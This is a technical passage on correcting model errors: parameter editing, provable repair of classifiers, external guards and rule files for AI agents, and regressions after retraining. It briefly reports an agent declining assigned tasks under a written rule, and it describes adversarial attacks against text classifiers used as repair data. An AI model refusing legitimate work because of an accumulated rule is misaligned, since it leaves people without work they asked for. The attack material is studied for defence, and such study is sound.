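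Even the successful correction only made the errors less common, which is useful in a product but nowhere near never repeating a known error. Repeated steps appeared in 37% of attempts on a set of harder tasks, down from 45%, as judged by a second language model. The ordinary LoRA update did almost as well on this measure, at 38%, but barely increased the number of tasks solved. False claims of success fell from about 24 to 20 per run of 89 tasks. The side effects were small. No general test score fell by more than 0.8 points, though the compressed version lost 3.1 points in one category of a broader test.

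### Editing selected parameters

If a few parameters cause an error, changing only those should do less harm than fine-tuning the whole model. Editing methods first search for these parameters and then compute new values for them.

Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, developed such a method for transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many image classifiers. It gives each parameter in one layer a suspicion score, which combines the following signs:

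- the parameter has a strong effect on the output;
- the loss on the misclassified images is sensitive to it;
- it connects to a neuron that is very active on those images and behaves differently on correctly classified ones.

The program then uses an evolutionary search to find new values for the 472 most suspicious parameters, about 0.01% of the layer. It starts with many random sets of values, mutates and mixes them, and keeps the sets that work best. It weights the share of target errors fixed ten times as heavily as the share of correct answers preserved.

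Ishimoto and colleagues tested this on 18 kinds of error, such as mistaking one class of object for another. On images that the search had not used, the edits corrected 74.7% of the target errors on average, ranging from 14.4% to 95.2%. The edits also made the model misclassify 1.5% of the images it had previously classified correctly, and 5.7% in the worst case. An older method, which changed 11 parameters on average, corrected only 17.1% of the target errors and introduced errors on 0.2% of the correctly classified images.

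The exchange looks much worse when counted in images. In the case with the highest repair rate, the edit corrected 20 of the 21 test images with the target error, but it caused the model to misclassify about 82 (0.9%) of the roughly 9,100 images it had previously classified correctly. In the case with the most damage, the edit corrected 12 of 13 images and caused about 490 new errors. These figures leave out any other errors that the edits happened to correct. A company might still accept such an exchange if the target error could kill somebody and it had checked that the new errors were harmless.

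Targeted repairs did much less for the language models in *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026). The paper tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 677 school maths problems, each in two versions that differed only in a name or in how a number was written, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The models got the original right but the altered version wrong on 29 to 45% of the problems, depending on the model.

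To locate the fault, the researchers copied a model's internal values from its run on the original problem into its run on the altered one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, which suggested that the fault lay in particular layers. It worked for only 3 of 60 failures in Mistral-7B and for none in Qwen2.5-7B.

Permanent corrections were far less successful, even for Llama. Fine-tuning three of its layers recovered 11.3% of its failures, and adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal values recovered 12.2%. For the other two models, the same methods recovered between 4.9% and 7.2%. One likely reason is that the copied values came from a correct run on the same problem and already contained much of what the model needed to solve it, whereas a permanent change has to suit every problem.

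Han and colleagues also tried ROME, a well-known editing method, on Qwen2.5-7B. ROME adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a layer's parameters, which changes the layer's output most for internal values that closely match the row. The edits caused a net loss of two cases out of 180, and most of the edited cases produced malformed answers. ROME was a poor fit for this task because it is designed for prompts about a subject and a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. Misreading the order of a date is not an error about that kind of fact either. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so success rates may differ for current systems.

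### Writing the correction as conditions

The methods described so far search for parameters that perform well overall. Provable repair expresses each required result as a mathematical condition, then searches for the smallest change to the model that meets every condition.

A scorer with two inputs shows how this works. It multiplies the inputs by the weights 1 and −1 and adds the results, and the sign of the total is its verdict. The case (1, 2) scores 1 − 2 = −1, but it should have been positive, and the engineers want it to score at least 0.5. If the new weights are w₁ and w₂, the condition is

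w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0.5

The score has to rise by 1.5, and the smallest change to the weights that achieves this is in the direction of the case itself, (1, 2). Adding t times (1, 2) to the weights raises the score by t(1² + 2²) = 5t, so t must be 0.3. The new weights are (1.3, −0.4), and the case scores exactly 0.5.

Before the change, the case (1, 3) was correctly negative, with a score of −2. It now scores 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1, so the repair has turned it positive. The engineers had put nothing in the remain set, and so nothing protected it. They add a second condition:

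w₁ + 3w₂ ≤ −0.5

The smallest change that meets both conditions gives the weights (2.5, −1), and the two cases then score 0.5 and −0.5. Protecting one case more than doubles the distance the weights have to move, from 0.67 to 1.5. Larger changes tend to disturb more unlisted cases.

Now suppose that (1, 1) must also be negative. The model is too simple to meet all three conditions, whatever its weights. The case (1, 2) lies halfway between (1, 1) and (1, 3), so its score is always the average of theirs, and the average of two negative numbers can't be 0.5.

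A solver can prove that no solution exists. Fine-tuning would keep failing, and as Sotoudeh and Thakur point out, the engineers could never rule out that a different step size would have worked. To meet all three conditions, the engineers need a model whose score can rise and then fall between (1, 1) and (1, 3).

### Repair as a linear program

Neural networks get this flexibility from activation functions, which make the output nonlinear. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, which switches the neuron off. The network is linear within each region of inputs that switches the same neurons on and off, so its output is like a surface made of flat facets. This complicates repair, because changing one parameter can both tilt the facets and move the borders between them.

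Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the complication by making two copies of the network. One copy stays as it was and decides which neurons are on. The other uses those decisions to compute the output, and engineers change a single layer of it. The borders can't move now, so the output changes in proportion to the change in parameters, Δ:

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ

Here N(x) is the old output for input x, N′(x) is the new one, and J(x) lists how strongly each parameter in the layer affects the output. The equation is exact however large the change. Each requirement therefore becomes a linear inequality, as it was for the simple scorer. Finding the smallest change is then a linear program, a standard problem that existing software solves efficiently.

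In one example, a network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 but should output something between −1 and −0.8. Changing one parameter by Δ₂ makes the output −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂, so any Δ₂ between 0.6 and 1 meets the requirement. A second requirement, for the input 1.5, depends on Δ₂ and on changes to other parameters. The solver meets both requirements with the smallest total change by setting Δ₂ to 0.6 and changing one other parameter by 1.13.

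When Sotoudeh and Thakur used this method on the best layer, the repaired model classified all 752 hard photographs correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning lowered that accuracy by more than twice as much. They tried ten layers, found repairs in seven and ran out of time on one. For the other two, the solver proved that no repair existed.

The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, because within a linear region, a shape with straight edges meets a linear requirement if all its corners do. Sotoudeh and Thakur took 100 clean images of digits, added fog to each, and required the right answer at every strength of fog from the clean image to the foggy one. Checking 16,024 corner points was enough to guarantee that the repaired network reads those 100 digits correctly across that whole range.

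The repair raised the model's accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5%, so it still misread about a third of them, and its accuracy on clean digits fell by 5.9 points. Repairing a different layer lowered clean accuracy by only 2.4 points but helped slightly less on other foggy digits. Fine-tuning with the smaller step size had helped more on those digits than either repair, while lowering clean accuracy by 3.2 points. The proof guarantees the correction on the listed digits but does not make it work better on others.

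The results were best on a network of 13,350 parameters that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Sotoudeh and Thakur enforced a safety rule on ten two-dimensional slices of the network's five-dimensional input space, because they had no practical way to compute all its regions in five dimensions. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other violations and introduced no errors in 5,466 cases the network had already handled correctly.

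Fu and Li identify two drawbacks. Keeping two copies doubles the number of parameters, and the facets no longer meet at their edges after the solver tilts them. The output can then jump between two almost identical inputs, which would be a serious flaw in a network that steers a car.

### A patch for one region

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, leaves the original network f untouched and adds a small patch network h, so that the new output is f(x) + h(x). The patch contains a linear correction p, which gives the right result throughout the faulty region, and a switch g, which is 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it. If σ stands for the ReLU and K is a number at least as large as any correction that p can make, the patch is

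h = σ(p + Kg − K) − σ(−p + Kg − K)

Suppose p is 1.5 and K is 10. Inside the region, g is 1 and the patch adds σ(1.5) − σ(−1.5) = 1.5. Where g is 0, the patch adds σ(−8.5) − σ(−11.5) = 0, so the network behaves as before.

If the switch is steep enough, regions that don't touch the faulty one keep the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the requirement still meet it. A new patch therefore can't undo an earlier one, which matters to a company with a growing list of known errors. In another collision-avoidance network, Fu and Li checked regions that were correct before the repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method made as many as 8% of them incorrect, while REASSURE made none incorrect. The guarantee holds only as long as f stays the same, because retraining changes the regions.

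Such precise patches correct hardly any errors beyond the ones they target. Fu and Li patched errors that a digit classifier had made on its 10,000 test images. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1% after ten patches, to 98.5% after 50 and to 99.0% after 100. The patched images alone account for these gains, so the patches had no visible effect on the classifier's other errors. They would satisfy the narrowest definition of an error class, which covers only the single recorded input, but would do little to prevent a similar error on the next foggy street or reworded request.

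Engineers can extend a patch to more inputs by attaching it to a later layer, where inputs with similar content tend to have similar internal values. The patch is then no longer guaranteed to affect only inputs close to the original one. Fu and Li applied 50 such patches to their 60-million-parameter image classifier, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

Each patch also enlarges the network. In the collision-avoidance network, a patch added 66 parameters on average, so correcting all 87 faulty regions added about 5,700 parameters to the original 3,000 or so. The method works only on networks made of linear pieces. Many transformers use smooth activation functions, so they have no linear regions to patch.

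### Repairing a text classifier

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied provable repair to two transformers that classify text, BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. The two tasks were judging whether a review is positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The errors came from adversarial attacks, which fool a classifier with misspellings, synonyms and other changes meant to preserve the meaning.

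Earlier provable methods for transformers changed only the final layer. With two possible labels, that layer has few parameters, so it can't satisfy many conditions at once. WARP changes the much larger layer before it. For each text, the gap is the score of the right label minus the score of its strongest rival, so a positive gap means a right answer. WARP looks for a small change β such that

gap + a·β ≥ 1 for each text in the repair set

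gap + b·β ≥ 0.3 for each text in the remain set

where a and b describe how strongly the change affects the gap for that text. Minimising the square of the change under linear conditions is called a quadratic program. WARP's program can temporarily miss conditions on the repair set in return for a penalty, which helps when one step can't satisfy them all.

The conditions rely on a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of the change as linear and is accurate only for small changes. WARP therefore takes a step, computes the real gaps and repeats. In the main experiments, it needed four to six rounds. It finishes successfully only when the real network meets every condition on the repair set, so this part of the guarantee comes from checking a finite list of cases.

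The guarantee for the remain set does depend on the approximation. For BERT, 14 of 800 reviews in the remain set ended slightly below the required gap, although all kept their labels.

WARP corrected every text in the repair set for all four combinations of model and task, with 47 to 108 texts in each. On 1,207 unseen attacks against DistilBERT's classification of reviews, it raised accuracy from 22.3% to 69.0%. Fine-tuning the whole model reached 50.2%, and this 18.8-point gap was WARP's largest lead over that method. On pairs of sentences, accuracy on unseen attacks rose only from 37.4% to 44.1% for DistilBERT and from 39.3% to 47.9% for BERT, which is about as accurate as guessing at random between two labels.

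General accuracy fell in every combination. DistilBERT dropped from 98.2% to 91.4% on ordinary reviews and from 99.2% to 83.8% on ordinary pairs of sentences. Changing the number of reviews in the remain set shows the trade-off clearly:

| Reviews in the remain set | Accuracy on unseen attacks | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 76.9% | 52.9% |
| 200 | 72.0% | 79.8% |
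| 800 | 69.0% | 91.4% |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 95.8% |

When repaired without a remain set, the classifier got nearly every ordinary review wrong, so the repair had in effect swapped its two labels. The swap also explains its excellent score on the attacks. The classifier got 20.9% of them right just before the repair, and swapping its labels would have raised this to 79.1%. Success on similar failures is therefore not enough to show that a correction worked, because a ruined model can score best on them.

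WARP also certifies a radius around each repaired text within which the label can't change. The radius is the gap divided by 2L, where L is an upper limit on how fast the gap can change. But the radius measures distance between the lists of numbers that enter the repaired layer, so nobody can tell from it whether replacing "film" with "movie" in the text would keep the label the same.

The certificate is also very conservative. When Hsu and colleagues changed the internal numbers at random, the label typically first changed at 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and at 250 to 400 times for BERT. Only five of the 1,207 real attacks on DistilBERT's reviews fell within 20 certified radii of a repaired text. The repaired classifier got 88% right at 20 to 25 radii, but only 47% beyond 50. Its success on new attacks is an experimental result that the certificate does not guarantee.

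### How far the guarantees are from the largest models

BERT, with about 110 million parameters, is the largest network that these three provable methods repaired in their experiments. The language model that Sandha and colleagues fine-tuned is roughly a thousand times larger. Size may be less of an obstacle than the type of output, since WARP needs to change only one layer, but a chatbot generates text instead of choosing between two labels. Hsu and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work, and they expect that the gap between right and wrong answers may need a new definition for such models.

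For the hotel assistant, engineers could try to define a gap at the point where it fills in the month of a booking. They would require "06" to score higher than "05" for each of the 60 training messages where it should. But the scores also depend on everything the assistant has written up to that point. If it chooses its words partly at random, it may reason differently the next time, and the condition would no longer cover what it has written. Engineers could not list a condition for every line of reasoning it might produce.

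Rounding can also break provable repairs, particularly because the methods look for the smallest change, which can leave no margin. In BF16, the scorer's repaired weights of 1.3 and −0.4 become about 1.2969 and −0.4004. The faulty case then scores 0.496, just below the 0.5 that the calculation had guaranteed. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a wider margin and rechecking every condition on the rounded parameters.

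For a large language model, fine-tuning with a broad remain set is more practical today, and the company has to measure how far the correction spreads. Provable repair is better suited to a small network that makes one narrow decision, such as whether a school bus's lights are flashing.

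## Enforcing a fix outside the model

The hotel chain could also prevent the wrong booking without changing the assistant's parameters. It could give the assistant a written rule about how British guests write dates. It could store the right response to the recorded message and return it without running the model. Or it could add a guard, which is ordinary code that checks each booking request and blocks the bad ones.

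A written rule is the easiest of these fixes to add, because it goes into the model's input along with the guest's message and requires no training. But the model may still not follow it. The rule only changes how likely the error is, so the chain needs as much testing to show that the error is gone as it would after fine-tuning.

A stored answer always works for the inputs on the list, because the model never handles them. The list has to include everything that affects the right answer, so the hotel's code must match the account's date format as well as the words of the question. Stored answers suit short questions that many people type identically, but somebody has to keep them up to date, because a stored answer about breakfast becomes a new error if the hotel changes its breakfast hours.

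### When a guard can guarantee "never"

A guard can cover a whole error class if code can recognise both the situation and the forbidden action. The hotel's error class meets this condition. The guard reads the account's date format, finds any ambiguous date in the guest's message and works out both readings, such as 5 June and 6 May. If the assistant then requests a booking for the month-first date, the guard blocks it and prompts the guest to choose.

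Suppose there are M exposures, the model attempts the forbidden action with probability q, and the guard misses a share m of those attempts. The expected number of repeats is M × q × m. Training lowers q, but testing can't show that q is zero. An exact guard makes m zero, so there are no repeats whatever q is. If the assistant still misread 60% of its 10,000 ambiguous dates a year, the guard would block all 6,000 wrong requests. The guarantee still holds after retraining, because retraining changes q but not the guard's code.

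The guard works only if every booking passes through it, on every copy, including bookings that a later version makes through a new tool. The engineers must also have thought of every way to write a date in figures, such as 5.6.26. And the system needs something safe to do instead, such as refusing, asking a person, or handing the case to an older version of the model that got it right. A programming agent that may not delete a folder can leave it there, but a car at speed on a freeway has no option that simple.

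Drug doses are another good case for a guard. If a patient may have 3,000 mg of a drug a day and has already had 2,900 mg, a pump can block a request for another 500 mg, whichever model made it. But the guard depends on the numbers it receives. If the limit is 10 mg per kilogram and a nurse enters a 70 kg patient's weight in pounds, as 154, the guard allows 1,540 mg instead of 700 mg.

### A ledger of 118 failures

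In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded what happened to such fixes in daily use. He is an independent researcher who keeps his job applications, language study and personal deadlines in one repository, a collection of files with a complete history of changes. Three AI agent tools edited it daily under a shared set of written rules. From early September to mid-October 2026, he kept a ledger of the agents' failures, the fixes, and whether each failure came back.

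Of the 118 failures, 39 recurred after the fix, 8 did not, and 71 were undetermined. A failure counted as not recurring only if at least seven days had passed without another of the same kind. For 53 of the undetermined failures, the study ended too soon to tell, and for the other 18, the records gave no evidence either way.

Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 83% recurred. This figure probably overstates how often the fixes failed, because a recurrence leaves a record and is easier to establish than an absence. It is also weak evidence about rules and guards in particular. In 57 cases the fix only corrected the affected document, which does not prevent the next mistake. Another 38 fixes were in code, and 23 added or changed a written rule.

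The largest category, with 48 failures, was documentation that no longer matched the files it described. For example, an agent would add a new skill (a file of instructions for one kind of task) and leave the old number of skills in several other documents. Thirteen of these failures recurred, and none was known to have been eliminated. Each new check stopped the exact pattern it was written for, but within one to nine days the documentation went out of date in some other way. As in the school bus dispute, whether the checks worked depends on whether the error is defined as one specific pattern or as stale documentation in general. The category's size depends on how hard the author looked, since audits on a single day found 35 of the 48 failures.

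### Replaying failures with and without the fix

To test whether the fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five of the failures. For each, he made two copies of the repository, one as it stood just before the fix and one with only that fix added. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
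|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old skill counts in the documentation | Check in code | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Check in code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a reset command | Guard | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task will take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

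The skill-count failure was the only one that recurred when its fix was absent. With the check in place, the repository blocked the agent's first attempt to save its work in two of three runs, listing the wrong lines and the true count. The agent then corrected the lines. In the third run, the agent declined the task because a different written rule required it to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The same rule stopped all six time-estimate runs.

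An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did attempt the time estimates. It gave at least double the true time in two of three runs without the written rule and two of three with it. The long dashes allow a more direct comparison, because a written ban on them was in force throughout. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 still used a long dash in 2 of 12 letters. One went through in a copy without the check. The check rejected the other, and the agent removed the dash.

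The paper's main conclusion is that newer models may no longer make the mistakes the rules were written to prevent. The evidence is thin. Three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, since 0.37³ is about 5%. No run attempted the reset command, so that replay didn't test the guard. The original failures also came from other models, and the reconstructed tasks may have left out whatever triggered them. Even the skill-count result, 3 of 3 against 0 of 2, would occur by chance one time in ten if the check did nothing. All the data come from one repository, whose owner wrote most of the fixes, chose the replays and settled disagreements about how to classify the failures.

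### Turning written rules into checks

The study cites a larger comparison, Sharma's *ContextCov* (2026), that supports the same conclusion. Sharma's system uses language models to turn a project's written instructions into checks in code, which developers can read and edit. Some checks intercept a programming agent's commands before they run, and others inspect the code the agent has written. Sharma tested 788 of these checks with an agent on 300 tasks from 12 open-source projects.

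With written instructions alone, 67.0% of the agent's final results followed every rule that the checks covered. With the checks and up to five rounds of correction, this rose to 88.3%. The checks eliminated every violation of the rules about commands and project structure, and all the remaining violations were in the code itself. The agent also solved slightly more tasks, 57.3% compared with 53.0%. When a second language model criticised the work instead, compliance was 50.3%, lower than with no feedback.

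The 88.3% is inflated because the checks that scored the results had also told the agent what to correct. This matters less for a known error, where the aim is to pass the check, if the check describes the error correctly. But the agent could finish without fixing every violation, and 35 of the 300 results still broke a rule. A company that wanted to ensure an error never recurred would have to reject those results.

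### When the guard has to recognise the situation

Some rules can't be turned into exact checks. In one of Sharma's examples, a rule forbids one component of a program from using another's storage keys as a shortcut for changing that other component. Code can't reliably detect when this has happened, so Sharma gives such rules to a language model, which only issues warnings because it may be wrong.

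The main objection to relying on guards is that a guard may depend on a model that makes its own errors, and this applies to most of what a driverless car does. Engineers can easily write the rule "do not move while a school bus is loading", but the guard relies on a neural network to detect the bus from sensor data. If the network misses the bus, the guard lets the car go. The error is then in perception rather than in the decision, and Templeton was least confident that robocars would stop repeating perception errors.

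The guard could have its own detector. In the fleet of 3,000 cars that would repeat its error 219 times a year, about two repeats would remain if the second detector missed one bus in 100 and its misses were independent of the first system's. If it missed half of the buses that the first system missed, about 110 would remain.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by forbidding more than they need to, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, and a map is enough to keep it off them. But the restriction also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well.

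Handing the decision to a person doesn't guarantee a right answer either, as the remote helper's "No" in Austin showed. People can also approve requests out of habit. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of its programming agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but people who approve so many may well stop reading them.

### What the rules cost

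Guards also block things they should allow. Suppose a British guest asks the hotel to move an arrival "from 05/06/2026 to 06/05/2026". The right booking is 6 May, but the guard refuses it because 6 May is also the month-first reading of 05/06/2026. Sharma had people check 384 of the violations that the system reported in existing code, and about 17% were false alarms. Some false alarms result from a deliberate choice to interpret unclear instructions strictly. For example, if a developer says to use one tool for installing software, the system blocks three others everywhere, even if the developer had only one folder in mind.

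Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and it made the same mistake again weeks later. It also missed a dangerous form of the reset command, with an extra setting between "git" and "reset". Another of his fixes, a program that kept his laptop's files up to date in the background, caused new failures. It set aside and restored unsaved edits 197 times, sometimes creating conflicts while an agent was working.

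As rules accumulate, they may also contradict one another. A hotel assistant told to ask about unclear dates, but never to ask guests to repeat themselves, has to break one of these rules when a guest gives an unclear date. The evidence that such conflicts do much harm is mixed. One experiment cited by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found that conflicting instructions had no significant effect on programming agents in 1,650 sessions. Conflicts between guards are more serious because they can leave the system with no permitted action, so engineers need to decide in advance which guard takes priority.

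Rules are much easier to add than to remove. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions written for programming agents through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The average file more than tripled in length, and Chakrabarti estimates that developers never individually delete 74.5% of instructions. Older instructions were less likely to be removed, which is consistent with people forgetting why they are there.

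An instruction is hard to remove safely when no one knows why it was added. If two instructions prevent the same error, deleting either one seems harmless, but deleting both brings the error back. The median file has 39 instructions, so a developer would have to test 2³⁹ versions, or about 550 billion, to rule out every such combination. In practice, people leave the file alone until they rewrite most of it at once, and these rewrites accounted for 67% of all deleted instructions. A rewrite can easily remove the only instruction that was preventing a known error.

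Chakrabarti's remedy is to add a comment beside each rule recording the failure that led to it. Only the people or programs maintaining the file can read these comments. In an experiment where language models maintained the instructions for 51 rounds, files without comments ended up 211% longer than necessary, compared with 1.4% for files with comments. Both versions were equally effective, meeting 44% of the hidden requirements. In public repositories, only 0.9% of instructions record a reason.

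Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests replaying old failures after each model upgrade and retiring the rules that no longer change anything. His 30 replays on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Retiring rules this way is sensible for matters of style. But a few clean replays are far too little evidence for retiring a guard against an error that a company has promised not to repeat, and an exact guard that rarely fires is almost no burden to keep.

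### Proving that the guard is correct

A guard is software, so it can have bugs too. Suppose the drug pump counts in tenths of a milligram and stores each total in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 32,767. Adding the requested 5,000 units to the 29,000 already given should make 34,000, but the total wraps around to −31,536. That is below the limit of 30,000, so the pump delivers the overdose. A few ordinary tests could easily miss this bug.

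Formal verification can rule out such bugs by proving that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. It used to take too much labor for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

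Nobody has to trust the language model that writes such a proof, because a small separate program checks every step and rejects any that is invalid. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for these models.

The proofs show that, on a modelled computer, each of 239 test programs built from the libraries finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. That would be a useful property for a guard, since a guard that crashes may let an action through. But the faulty pump doesn't crash, so its engineers would also have to state and prove that no delivery ever takes the true total above the limit.

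Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. A valid proof could show that a guard blocks every command in which "reset" directly follows "git", but the guard would still miss the form with an extra setting between the two words. A proof about a car's guard would have to start from what the perception network reports. It could show that the car never moves while the network reports a loading school bus, but it would guarantee nothing about a bus the network missed.

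## Why retraining brings old errors back

Retraining leaves the hotel's guard untouched, but it can undo a correction inside the model. Such a correction consists only of parameter values, which retraining replaces with others that lower the average loss over a large dataset. The new version can therefore misread 05/06/2026 again, even if it is better than the old one on almost every measure.

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon introduced the usual way of measuring this problem by comparing old and new image classifiers one picture at a time. They called a picture a negative flip if the old model gets it right and the new model gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse happens. When a known error comes back, one version gets the case wrong, a corrected version gets it right, and a later version gets it wrong again, so the last change is a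 negative flip.

### Counting the cases an update loses

Suppose a company runs an old and a new version on the same 10,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 |

The new version corrected 500 old errors and made 300 new ones, called negative flips. Yan and colleagues divide the negative flips by the total number of cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 3%. Other researchers divide by the 9,000 cases that the old version got right, which gives a conditional negative flip rate of 3.3%. The conditional rate is more useful to someone who relies on a case that works today and wants to know the chance that the new version will get it wrong.

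Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, also measure the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. In this example, that share is 300 out of 800, or 37.5%. A customer used to the old version's mistakes would find more than a third of the new version's mistakes unfamiliar.

The two accuracies don't determine these figures. With the same 90% and 92% accuracy, the number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 800, so a company has to compare the versions case by case.

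Suppose the company has corrected 500 errors, and each correction has a 3.3% chance of being lost at the next update. About 17 errors would return. If the losses were independent, the chance that the update would preserve every correction would be about one in 23 million.

Corrections that rely on the same parameters tend to fail together, so real losses are not independent. If the 500 corrections fell into 50 groups of ten, and each group survived or failed as a whole, the average number lost would still be 17. But the company would have an 18% chance of losing none, and otherwise it would lose at least ten.

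Applying the 3.3% to corrected cases is also a guess, because it is an average over all the cases the old version got right. The rate may be higher for corrected cases, since they were hard enough that an earlier version got them wrong, or lower if the company gave them extra weight in training.

### The same data, trained twice

An error can return even if nobody changes anything on purpose. Training from scratch starts from random parameters and usually goes through the examples in a random order. Many sets of parameters give almost the same average loss, and these random choices determine which set training reaches. The resulting models tend to agree on easy cases and differ on some harder ones.

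Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both got 78.3% of the test pictures right, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If each model was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, on 5.2% of the pictures. They also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, twice on the same data and counted the negative flips directly. The error rate rose only from 30.24% to 30.29%, but 6.44% of the pictures flipped from right to wrong, which is about 3,200 new errors on the standard test set of 50,000 pictures.

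The two networks still shared most of their errors. If their errors had been unrelated, about 21% of the pictures would have flipped. Some pictures are hard for both networks, just as some inputs are hard for separately written programs.

Cai and colleagues found the same instability in parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences. They trained two kinds of parser twice each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Depending on the parser, the first version got 3.4% to 3.7% of whole sentences right that the second got wrong. The rate for individual words was about 1.6%, but these errors made up nearly a fifth of the second version's mistakes.

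Reusing the same random seed can make a training run repeatable, but it doesn't prevent old errors from returning. An update normally changes the data or the program, and the same seed then leads to a different model.

The instability also makes it hard to tell whether a correction worked. If the hotel chain adds 60 messages, retrains once and finds the error gone, either the messages or the new random start may have removed it. To find out which, its engineers would have to train several models with the messages and several without. Experiments on the other causes of flips have the same problem, because retraining on more data or with a new design usually involves a new random start too.

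### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can undo an earlier correction, although it seems safer because it starts from the old model's parameters. It will change any parameter if doing so lowers the loss on the new examples, including parameters that the correction depends on.

The toy lane model can forget its correction in a single step. Engineers had taught it to recognise a closed lane with a cone density of 0.6 and a roughness of 0.2, which left its parameters at 1.6 and 1.2. It then braked for cones stored on the shoulder of an open lane, where the measurements were 0.7 and 0. Suppose the engineers correct this too. Since the model wrongly answered "closed", the perceptron rule subtracts each measurement from its own parameter:

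w₁ = 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9

w₂ = 1.2 − 0 = 1.2

The open lane now scores 0.63, and the car no longer brakes. But the closed lane scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.78, which is also below the threshold of 1. The car drives into the closed lane again, as it did before the first correction.

The model can handle both lanes. Three more training steps, alternating between the lanes, bring its parameters to 1.4 and 1.6. The closed lane then scores 1.16 and the open one 0.98, so both answers are right. The error on the closed lane had returned because the second correction did not include that lane.

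Large networks forget in the same way, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's fine-tuned image classifier did, though nobody can follow the arithmetic by hand.

Keeping the old examples in the training data helps, but it doesn't prevent every negative flip, where the new model gets wrong an example that the old one got right. Yan and colleagues started a new model from the old model's parameters and trained it on an enlarged dataset, and it still had negative flips. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the same pretrained network twice to recognise plants and animals. On 7.8% of the test pictures, the first version was right and the second was wrong, although their error rates differed by less than half a percentage point.

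### Corrections lost in a new dataset

Companies also rebuild their training data between versions, and a correction that exists only as a few examples can be lost. The hotel's 60 messages made up 0.01% of a dataset of 600,000. If the next dataset has 6 million messages, their share falls to 0.001%, and they have a tenth of the influence on the average loss.

The examples may not reach the new dataset. A program that removes near-duplicates could reduce the 60 messages to six, because they use only six wordings. A privacy rule could delete every conversation more than a year old. Relabelling is worse, because it can reverse the correction. If the company sends the data to American annotators without the guests' account settings, they may mark 6 May as the right reading of 05/06/2026. Training on those labels would teach the model to repeat the error, and a check that only counted the messages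 would miss the problem because all 60 would still be there.

Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, provide indirect evidence about dilution. They studied active learning, in which developers repeatedly choose new examples for people to label, add them to the training data and train again. Accuracy rose with each round. The negative flip rate fell as the data grew on a set of pictures with ten categories, but rose on a harder set with 100 categories.

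They then made seven of the 15 categories rare by cutting the available training pictures from 500 each to 100, and they weighted the test towards those seven. The flip rate, which had fallen from round to round with balanced data, now rose. Benkert and colleagues suggest that a model fits a few examples too closely, so its answers on similar cases shift whenever the training data changes. The same could happen with corrective examples, which are usually far rarer than these categories, each of which made up one in 47 of the available pictures. However, the experiment did not include any corrections.

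Retraining a model on more data can break many cases it used to handle correctly while barely improving its overall accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained a large language model to turn requests to a voice assistant into commands, first with four-fifths of the available data and then with all of it. Accuracy rose by 0.11 percentage points, from 86.86% to 86.97%, but the model's output for 2.61% of the requests went from right to wrong. A user who asks about traffic in the same words every morning might find that the request stops working after the update.

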